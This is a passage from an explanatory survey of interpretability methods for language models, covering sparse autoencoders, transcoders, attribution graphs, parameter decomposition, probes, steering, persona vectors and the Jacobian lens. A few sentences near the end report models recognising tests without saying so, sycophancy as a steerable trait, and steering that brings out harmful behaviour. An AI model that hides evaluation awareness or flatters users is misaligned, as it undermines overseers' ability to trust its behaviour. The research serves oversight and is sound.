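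That evidence has to concern superposition itself, which *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes from neurons with several meanings. The neurons with activations a + b and a − b, for example, each respond to two quantities, even though two dimensions are enough to represent both separately. A neuron with several meanings is therefore weak evidence for superposition. Superposition can also occur in vectors that have no neurons, so finding neurons with single meanings is only weak evidence that it is absent elsewhere in the model.

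### Learning a dictionary of features

If an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, one can try to recover the list from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that does this. Given an activation vector x from one point in the model, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, W_enc, turns x into a list f of feature strengths, which is usually much longer than x. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. The SAE uses it to rebuild x as x̂. Training minimises

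L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ)

where the first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilt the vector and the second adds a cost for every active feature. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the SAE could rebuild x from a blend of hundreds of entries, and there would be no pressure for any of them to mean something.

This penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a single feature has a true strength of 2 and λ is 0.4, the SAE minimises (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which gives f = 1.8. Later designs avoid much of this error by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, or by setting every feature below a threshold to zero and leaving the others unchanged.

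The part of x that the SAE does not rebuild, x − x̂, is the error term. Researchers can add it back so that the model runs exactly as before, but they have no interpretation of it. Some of the error may come from features missing from the dictionary, but an SAE with a correct dictionary can still leave some. For example, when the first two features in the triangle are active at 1, an encoder that reads along the three directions gives each of those two a strength of 0.5. The SAE then rebuilds only half of the vector, although both features are in its dictionary.

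In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied an SAE to the one-layer model whose median neuron had scored 0 out of 14. They split its 512 neurons into thousands of features, which raters found much easier to interpret than the neurons. A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Adly Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

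The bridge experiment is good evidence that the direction affects the model's output. It doesn't show whether another SAE would have found the same features, or whether a simpler method would have done as well.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the model, but an explanation also has to cover how the next layer turns those features into others. The MLP's neurons stand between the two sets of features, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder replaces them. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the input x of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output y:

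f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

The connection between a feature and one in a later layer is now a single number, apart from effects that pass through attention or other features. If the earlier feature has the output vector (1, 2) and the later one has input weights (3, −1), the connection has weight 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. With an activation of 2, the earlier feature raises the later feature's input by 2.

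Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ at layer 3 = W(1→3)a₁ + W(2→3)a₂ + W(3→3)a₃

Here a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations at layers 1 to 3, and each W holds the output vectors from one layer to another. A feature that matters across many layers then needs only one entry, which makes the circuits much simpler. The sparsity penalty passes each activation through a function that levels off, so the penalty for a very strong feature is only slightly larger than for a moderately strong one.

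The researchers trained such transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested the small model's largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, by replacing all the model's MLP layers with it. The most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The test left out the easiest prompts, and errors in early layers compound in later layers. Even so, a replacement that predicts a different token half the time can't be a full account of the original, and when the predictions match, the two may have reached them by different steps.

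### From patching by hand to automated search

Finding the first circuits in language models took a lot of manual work. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They patched one set of activations after another and found 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, some reduce attention to the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

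Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated much of the search in 2023 with a method called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It starts with every connection between the model's heads and MLP layers and works backwards from the output. At each connection, it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the output by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. On a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a date range with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

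The threshold determines how large the circuit is, and the order of the search can affect which connections it includes. When one connection backs up another, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the finished circuit omits the backup. ACDC also used whole attention heads and MLP layers as its parts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that parts of that size play many unrelated roles, which is why they build circuits from features.

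### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces one output on one prompt back through the features that contributed to it. Ameisen and colleagues construct it as follows:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and save its activations.
2. Replace the MLP layers with transcoder features, and add the error terms so that every layer's output is exactly right again.
3. Fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their saved values, so that the direct connections between features become linear.
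4. For each pair of connected features, multiply the activation of the earlier one by the weight of the connection. This number is the strength of the link.
5. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the output.
6. Group features with similar roles by hand.

Because the connections are linear, the values of the links into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 3 from "Dallas", 0.5 from "state" and −0.5 from an error term. Its total input is 3, mostly from "Dallas". Nothing in the graph leads into an error term, so the graph can't show where the −0.5 comes from.

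A full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt. Step 5 typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links often remain, so the published diagrams show groups of features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked well enough across their cases.

Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to that token. In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" hardly appears in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it affects the output mainly by changing where the heads attend. The graph would miss a behaviour that depended mostly on where the heads attend.

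### Testing the step from Dallas to Texas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, first ran the Dallas experiment that Arora and colleagues later repeated with neurons. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". In the attribution graph, the "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of some capital. Both routes lead to features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

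The graph describes the model with its MLP layers replaced, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's predictions on the original model. They chose their groups of features first, then suppressed each group by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

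In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to identify the features for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone because the circuit predicts this particular wrong answer, while a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would give no reason to expect it.

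Swaps that replaced Texas with something other than a US state needed a stronger intervention. The intervention method also guarantees some of the agreement between graph and model, because it holds activations at set values up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer, which the intervention doesn't guarantee. They picked the example because their graph-based method worked on it, and they got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

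Arora and colleagues found the same six groups among the neurons of another model, so the groups probably aren't an artefact of the transcoder. But their result also weakens the argument for training a transcoder, at least for questions like this one.

### Why a circuit for one prompt is easier

A description of the whole model would need connections that hold on every prompt. The weights between transcoder features don't depend on the prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features that seem unrelated. Some of these features are never active together, so the connection between them has no effect.

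Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these interference weights as a central obstacle to understanding circuits globally. The group turned to graphs for single prompts mainly to avoid them. In the triangle, a simple case of the problem, each feature has a weight of −0.5 on the readout of the other two only because there are too few dimensions for all three. Someone looking at the weights alone might conclude that this suppression serves a purpose.

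Ameisen and colleagues try to correct for this by multiplying each weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

corrected weight = V × average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and later features, and the averages run over a large body of text. If the features never occur together, the corrected weight is zero. The remaining connections are much easier to interpret, but the correction also moves some tiny weights to the top of the list, so the result depends heavily on which features happen to occur together in the text. The correction also handles inhibition badly. A feature that always switches another off is never active at the same time as it, so their connection gets a weight of zero even though it matters.

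### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into components, whereas SAEs and transcoders split its activations. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They argued that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so researchers should look for them there. They wanted components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few needed for any one input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method required a lot of computation. Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues reduced the computation in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) by using much smaller components. They also trained a function to estimate which components matter on each input.

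The method splits a weight matrix into pieces, each of which reads its input along one direction and writes its output along another. For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate of its input and triples the second splits into one piece that doubles and one that triples. On the input (1, 0), the tripling piece contributes nothing, so deleting it doesn't change the result. In a language model, the test is whether the final output stays the same when a piece is deleted. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can also handle mechanisms that overlap.

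Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add a stricter requirement. Removing any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, must leave the output unchanged. Suppose one piece raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both would count as unneeded under a simple test, but removing only one changes the logit by 5, so both count as needed under the strict test.

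The strict test also rules out components that act as a lookup table, where each training example has its own component that reproduces the model's output on that example and is switched off on all others. These components would match the model's output perfectly but have no connection to how the model works. They fail the strict test because other components can be partly on at the same time, which spoils the output. During training, an adversarial search looks for the removals that do the most damage, and the components must still reproduce the model's output under those removals.

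Bushnaq and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces in total and an average of 205 at each token position. When they allowed more pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas transcoders with larger dictionaries kept using the extra entries, partly by splitting broad features into narrower ones. With the usual training objectives, parameter decomposition also lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when both methods had the same objective, though the transcoders then did worse on objectives they hadn't been trained on.

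Parameter decomposition is particularly useful for attention, where transcoders are of little use. In layer 1, a pair of pieces makes several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced this attention, while removing other pieces of the same kind had little effect. Someone studying each head separately would have missed that a single mechanism spans them. Balsam of Goodfire also expects parameter decomposition to be the right tool for attention.

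Another experiment shows that a small circuit can pass an ordinary test while missing most of the computation. On the text "< u , v", the model gives a probability of 0.547 to the closing bracket ">". Using an ordinary test, Bushnaq and colleagues found a circuit of 14 pieces that predicts the bracket. That circuit failed completely under adversarial removals, and they needed 158 pieces. The smaller circuit did show some of the main routes, and removing two of its pieces from the original model cut the bracket's probability to 0.046. Other small circuits with good faithfulness scores might also need more pieces to pass a harder test.

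Bushnaq and colleagues think the weights are closer to the mechanism because every combination of pieces is a valid set of weights for the original network. A transcoder has more units than the layer it replaces, often of a different type, so it can perform computations that the original layer could not. Staying within the original network's valid weights is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that the pieces are the right ones. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a piece is, and their graphs show how strongly pieces influence one another but not what function connects them. With only the needed pieces running, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8–12% of its training. A longer adversarial search of 320 steps still finds removals that wreck the output.

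The practical results are mixed so far. By changing the output of one piece, the researchers made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. They had deliberately chosen an easy case, and conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The computation required is another obstacle for larger models. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces it by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. Balsam says that Goodfire has combined parameter decomposition with targeted training to remove German from a language model while keeping Dutch.

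### The charge of reductionism

Anderson's argument that more is different suggests an objection to this view. A list of features, however long, might leave out the organisation that produces the behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues agree that identifying the building blocks is not enough and write that "we need to know how they interact". A circuit is a claim about those interactions. In the Dallas example, no single feature contains the answer, which comes from the "Texas" and "capital" features acting together. Balsam draws a similar distinction between knowing the periodic table and knowing chemistry.

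Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final 6 and 9, while others estimate the sum's size. Combining them gives 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, which has the correct tens digit but the wrong last digit.

The addition also has to take more than one step, because a single feature can't pick out sums equal to 5 just by adding a contribution from each number and firing when the total is positive. Such a feature would need positive totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same numbers in the same positions, so their two totals add up to the same positive amount. At least one of them must therefore be positive, and the feature would also fire on a sum of 4 or 6. The model needs intermediate features, and the graph contains them.

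This is a good reply to the complaint that circuit research looks at parts in isolation, but a weaker one to the view that a higher level needs its own description. The short account that goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin is a higher-level description, but people wrote it by grouping features they had judged to be similar. The underlying circuit is much larger and covers only one prompt.

### If the neurons are clean

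Cammarata complains that researchers who extract features usually end up ignoring the original network. Ameisen and colleagues had already conceded part of this in 2025. They found that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations, and wrote that one could build useful attribution graphs from neurons instead of transcoder features. They preferred the transcoder because it gave simpler circuits. That reason would still hold even if every neuron had one clear function, because a person has to follow the circuit, and inneratom-ai found that the number of neurons per token grows with model size.

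Balsam still sees a role for learned features in the residual stream, where he expects researchers to use a method related to the SAE. Bushnaq and colleagues, a group that includes Goodfire researchers, wrote in April that neurons, heads and layers don't always correspond to single interpretable computations. So researchers at Goodfire, which published Cammarata's essay, disagree about how widely the neuron view applies.

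The disagreement is partly about what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues had in mind the things that have their own neurons in a sufficiently large network. By that definition, the neuron that covers many kinds of car in Cammarata's small vision models holds several features, though Cammarata would reply that they are all cars. Both sides can therefore accept that features share neurons, but they disagree about whether unrelated features do, and whether later layers then separate them. To defend superposition among neurons, its supporters would need a circuit in a current model where both happen, as seemed to be the case with the car and dog neurons of 2019.

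## The view that meaning lies in patterns across many neurons

Researchers who take the population view start with the joint activity of many neurons and treat each neuron's job as a separate question, so they can leave open whether car and dog features share neurons. Neuroscientists reached this position first. Saxena and Cunningham (2019), in *Towards the neural population doctrine*, reviewed work that analysed many brain cells together and saw a trend towards treating populations as the essential unit of computation. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine in cognitive neuroscience*, wrote that this doctrine was catching up with the older one, which treats the single neuron as the unit. Their first core concept is the state space, which has one axis for each neuron. The activity of 1,000 neurons at one moment is a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, and an activation vector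 in a language model can be described in the same way.

### What a population can hold that its neurons don't

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 experiment as evidence that studies of single neurons can easily miss organisation. In it, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed the activity of 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both the objects and their order. In some blocks of trials they then judged whether a second sequence matched the first (recognition), and in others they picked out the two objects in order (recall). Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular object in one of the tasks.

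The researchers added noise to each neuron's data until its average response no longer distinguished the two tasks. By combining the neurons' responses, they could still work out which task the monkey was doing. Accuracy began at chance and rose as the trial went on and the monkey had more to remember.

A made-up case with two neurons and two objects shows how this can happen:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
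|---|---|---|
| Recall, cup | 1 | 1 |
| Recall, ball | 0 | 0 |
| Recognition, cup | 0 | 1 |
| Recognition, ball | 1 | 0 |

If cups and balls are equally common, each neuron fires in half of the recall trials and half of the recognition trials, so neither alone carries any information about the task. But the task is recall when both neurons fire or neither does, and recognition when only one fires. A weighted sum was enough in the earlier case of a + b and a − b, but no single weighted sum can separate these two cases, so a later layer would need a nonlinear step to recover the task.

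Mixed responses also let a population's activity spread over more dimensions, so a simple readout can separate more groupings of the task conditions. The monkeys' trials came in 24 combinations of task and objects, and Rigotti and colleagues estimated that the neural activity could spread over all 24 available dimensions. For simulated neurons that each responded to one thing, the estimate was below 8. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the brain relies on the extra dimensions, but this is only a correlation.

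Neuroscientists also had a practical reason for studying populations of neurons. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) points out that brain scanners average over hundreds of thousands of neurons, which makes single-neuron analysis impractical. This problem doesn't arise in artificial networks, so the argument for studying populations there depends on whether they reveal things that descriptions of single neurons miss.

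### Adding up weak signals

A group of neurons has a statistical advantage over a single neuron even when every neuron responds to the same thing. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 0.5 standard deviations higher on true statements than on false ones, and its activations follow a bell curve in both cases. The best rule is to guess "true" whenever the activation is above the midpoint between the two averages. This rule is right about 60% of the time, or Φ(0.25), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean.

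If 100 such neurons vary independently, averaging their responses leaves the difference between the two conditions unchanged and makes the standard deviation ten times smaller. The conditions are then 5 standard deviations apart, and the same rule is right about 99% of the time, or Φ(2.5).

Neurons rarely vary independently, though. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, the accuracy of the average of N neurons is

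accuracy = Φ( 0.25 × √( N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ) )

With ρ = 0.1, averaging 100 neurons gives the right answer only about 78% of the time, and adding more neurons can't raise this above about 79%, because averaging can't remove variation that all the neurons share.

How much the shared variation reduces accuracy depends on how it aligns with the signal. Suppose half of the neurons are more active on true statements and the other half on false ones, while the shared variation still raises and lowers the activity of all of them together. Subtracting one half's activity from the other's cancels the shared variation, and accuracy with 100 neurons is slightly higher than with 100 independent ones.

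The same prompt normally produces the same activations in a language model, so they lack the noise found in biological neurons. But activations also vary with properties of the text other than the one being studied, such as topic, style and length, and these affect many neurons at once. If all the true statements in a dataset are about geography, a method that combines thousands of neurons to detect truth may instead detect geography very accurately.

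### Probes, difference vectors and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. A common version computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation vector at one point in the model and p is the estimated probability that the text has the property. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. An even simpler method subtracts two averages:

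v = (average h with the property) − (average h without it)

Both methods give one direction in activation space, as an SAE does for each of its features. But unlike with an SAE, the researcher chooses the property beforehand and supplies the examples, so neither method can reveal a property that nobody thought to look for.

The two directions can differ. Suppose a property raises neuron 1's activation by one standard deviation and doesn't affect neuron 2, while unrelated variation moves the two neurons together, with a correlation of 0.8. The difference vector is (1, 0), and it classifies about 69% of cases correctly. The best probe has weights in the proportion 1 to −0.8, because subtracting neuron 2 removes some of the unrelated variation, and it classifies about 80% correctly. Anyone who took the probe's weights as a description of the network would wrongly conclude that the property lowers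 neuron 2's activation.

To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of a direction to its activations while it runs:

h ← h + αv

α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. The difference vector is the more natural choice for this purpose because it is the change that accompanies the property.

Andy Zou and colleagues named this family of methods in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They compared activations on contrasting prompts, such as instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, and used the main direction of difference to monitor and control a model. Dan Hendrycks, one of Zou's co-authors, and Laura Hiscott later defended this approach with a broader argument about complex systems.

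In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the procedure for character traits, using two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For a trait such as sycophancy, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it and questions likely to bring it out. The model under study answers the questions under both sets of instructions, and the researchers compute the difference between its average activations on the two sets of answers.

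Adding the resulting vector made the model express the trait more strongly. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on various datasets and measured how far this moved the activations along each vector. The shift along a trait's vector correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed that trait. Shifts along the vectors for other traits also correlated with it, at 0.34 to 0.86. The vectors are therefore useful for predicting how training will change a model, but they don't cleanly separate one trait from another.

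### Loops

A single direction suits a property that a text has more or less of, such as sycophancy. The days of the week have a different structure, because Sunday leads back to Monday. A network can represent them as points on a circle:

h = m + cos(360° × k/7) u + sin(360° × k/7) v

Here k numbers the days from 0 to 6, m is the centre of the circle, and u and v are two perpendicular directions. Rotating the circle by one-seventh of a turn moves every day to the next. No single steering vector can do this, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday.

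Steering along a straight line can also leave the circle. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the activation is only 22% of the radius from the centre, in a region that corresponds to no day. Seven separate probes, one for each day, could all work perfectly without revealing the circle, because each day is the circle's furthest point in its own direction. *Neural population geometry* (2021) proposes studying the geometry of such shapes, called manifolds, to understand both brains and artificial networks.

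### Words and their roles

Word order causes another difficulty for simple sums of directions. If a sentence's vector were just the sum of its words' vectors, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same one. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, investigate whether networks solve this with a scheme that one of them, Paul Smolensky, proposed in 1990. In a tensor product representation, every word, or filler, comes with a role such as subject or object:

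E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the filler's vector f by every number in the role's vector r. W and b then turn the result into a vector of the right size for the network.

Take two words, "dog" as subject and "man" as object, and leave out W and b. Let dog = (2, 1), man = (1, 3), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). Then

dog ⊗ subject = (2, 2, 1, 1)

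man ⊗ object = (1, −1, 3, −3)

sum = (3, 1, 4, −2)

With the roles swapped, the sum is (3, −1, 4, 2), so the two arrangements have different vectors. Adding the word vectors without roles would give (3, 4) both times. Every number in each sum depends on both words, but a later layer can recover either word exactly. Averaging the numbers in each pair of the first sum gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is the subject, "dog". Half the difference within each pair gives (1, 3), which is "man". The first pair is the earlier toy case of a + b and a − b, with a = 2 and b = 1.

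McCoy and colleagues first tested the idea on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. In these networks, an encoder turns the list into one or more vectors, and a decoder produces the answer from them. They fitted a tensor product formula to the encoder's vectors, then gave the decoder the formula's output in place of those vectors. They trained ten copies of each of the 12 combinations of four network designs and three tasks. When the formula's roles gave each letter's position from both ends of the list, the decoder still got the whole answer right over 99% of the time on average in 11 combinations, and 97.3% of the time in the other.

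How well the formula fits depends on the roles assigned to the letters. When all letters had the same role, which discards their order, the formula worked badly except for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, which don't need the original order. A scheme with 729 roles also did worse than the successful one with 21, so the good fit doesn't come simply from having more numbers to adjust.

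The same kind of structure appeared in seven large language models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The formula also fitted their representations of sentences containing pairings of word and role that were absent from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as a subject. This counts against the idea that a model learns a separate direction for every pairing. In another test, McCoy and colleagues edited the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from the subject to the object. The network then behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

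The researchers have to propose the roles themselves, and a scheme more detailed than the network's own can also fit well. The fitted formula describes how the finished representation is organised, but not how the network builds it.

### The Jacobian lens

Probes and tensor products both require a guess about what to look for. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a method that needs no such guess, though it can only answer in single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that lists how much each number in an output would change if one slightly changed each number in an input. The method has four steps:

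1. Run the model on 1,000 prompts that resemble its training text.
2. For a given layer, compute how a tiny change to the residual stream at one position would affect the final layer's residual stream at that position and at each later one.
3. Average these tables over all the positions and prompts. The result is one matrix for the layer, J.
4. To read an activation h from that layer, multiply it by J and let the model's usual last step turn the result into a score for every token.

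In symbols,

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, for all t′ ≥ t

readout = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

where t and t′ are token positions, norm is the final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns a vector into logits. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

Averaging over prompts separates a concept from its use in a single prompt. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the logit of "spider" by 0.3 on each of ten prompts, and raises the logit of "8" by 1 only on the one prompt about legs. On that prompt "8" rises more than "spider", but over all ten prompts the average increase is 0.3 for "spider" and 0.1 for "8".

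An older method, the logit lens, skips J and applies the model's last step directly to h. It works well in late layers but less well in earlier ones. Neel Nanda, in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), notes that most of the new lens's advantage in Anthropic's tests comes from including later positions. For example, after the words "Michael Jordan", a model may already have retrieved "basketball", even though that is unlikely to be the next word.

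Another alternative, the tuned lens, fits a linear map that predicts the model's final output from h. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip ahead to the answer. Nanda attributes this to the fitted map picking up everything that correlates with h, including results that later layers have yet to compute. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) works out when an averaged Jacobian matches the best linear fit. If h is a single variable with a normal distribution, the average slope of a function of h equals the slope of its best straight-line fit. For example, with f(h) = h³ and a standard normal h, both slopes are 3. But if h is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3 while the fitted line has a slope of 1. Activations built from a few active features can be far from normal, so the two kinds of lens can give different readings.

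### What the lens finds

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens gave "spider" a high score, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would become one with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6", the number of legs on an ant.

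On 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This counts against the objection that the "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", because both swaps should then start to work at the same depth. Nanda finds this convincing, but in a replication on another model, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some prompts.

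A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model named. Across 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were already weak in the lens before the swap, especially number words.

The lens can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tries to overcome this restriction. The readout is also an unordered list, so it could contain "dog", "man" and "bite" without showing who bit whom. Tensor products represent that information. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise.

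Outside tests have had mixed results. Nanda's group reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens made from only 25 prompts. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the new lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested, with both 30 and 150 text sequences. Too little text is probably not the reason, since Nanda's group needed so few prompts. GPT-2 is a much smaller and older model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the structure they found depends on size.

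The lens is also an unreliable detector so far. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether the lens could detect that a model had recognised a test without mentioning it. The measure was the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic's readout had a median of 0.531 over four benchmarks. A longer list of relevant words raised the median to 0.717, but one benchmark stayed near chance.

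In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) introduced a refinement, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens weights every position in the training text equally, and some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, this weighting mostly removes the groups that give poor readings. The J++ lens also uses a modified backward pass from an earlier variant, the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, this backward pass is RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used to find neurons, and it gives cleaner readings in early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than either predecessor, but they describe the work as preliminary.

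### Information that the model doesn't use

The main objection to population methods is that reading a property, or changing behaviour by pushing on a direction, may reveal little about how the network works. A small example shows both problems. Suppose the property c appears in two coordinates, u = c and v = c, while a third coordinate, z, is always 0 on ordinary text. The network computes

output = 2u + 5z

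A probe on v predicts c perfectly, but removing v doesn't change the output because the network doesn't use it. Steering along z changes the output strongly, even though z plays no part in the network's normal behaviour.

Hu and colleagues cite evidence of the first problem in real systems. Researchers can decode the category of a visible object from many parts of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those parts predicts how people categorise it. Language models can encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. Researchers usually test whether a system uses the information by intervening on it, for example with ablation or patching.

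Gurnee and colleagues ran such a test on passages in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all the tasks, and they swapped it for "French" each time. After the swap, the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. The lens reading was equally good evidence in every task that the information was present, but only the swap could show which tasks depended on it.

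The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, yet no character counts appeared in the lens. Number words did appear when researchers asked for the count, and swapping them changed the answer. So the absence of something from the lens doesn't prove that the model isn't tracking it.

A useful check on steering is to test which part of a vector causes the effect. Gurnee and colleagues made a difference vector for each of many concepts, using the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that concept. They split each vector into two parts, one made of 16 lens directions, with only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and the other containing the remainder. They then scaled both parts to the same strength. Swapping the lens part changed which item the model was likely to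 name in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. This difference is partly a result of the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words.

A similar but more informative test of reasoning used vectors for the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions. Swapping the lens part of the vectors changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers also held the relevant lens directions at their original values, swapping the remainder worked 6% of the time. Most of what a probe could read about the unspoken step therefore had little direct influence on the answer.

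Steering results are hardest to interpret when the model writes a long text. In one experiment, suppressing directions for words such as "fake" brought out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before. Nanda suggests this may be partly because the intervention stops the model from writing those words, which changes everything it writes afterwards. Nanda still expects some real effect, but puts more trust in changes to a single answer, as in the spider example.

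Hu and colleagues add that even a causal effect doesn't establish what a component does. They ask researchers to say beforehand which operation they think the component performs, what should change when they alter it, and what should stay the same. The Spanish experiment comes close to this standard, because the swap changed some answers and left other abilities intact, but it identifies only a variable that the model uses. To explain how earlier layers compute that variable, or how later layers turn "spider" into "8", researchers would also have to trace the circuit.

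## The view that the whole system should be studied first

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott argue that it is a mistake to start with a network's parts, as circuit tracing does.

### The case against starting with the parts

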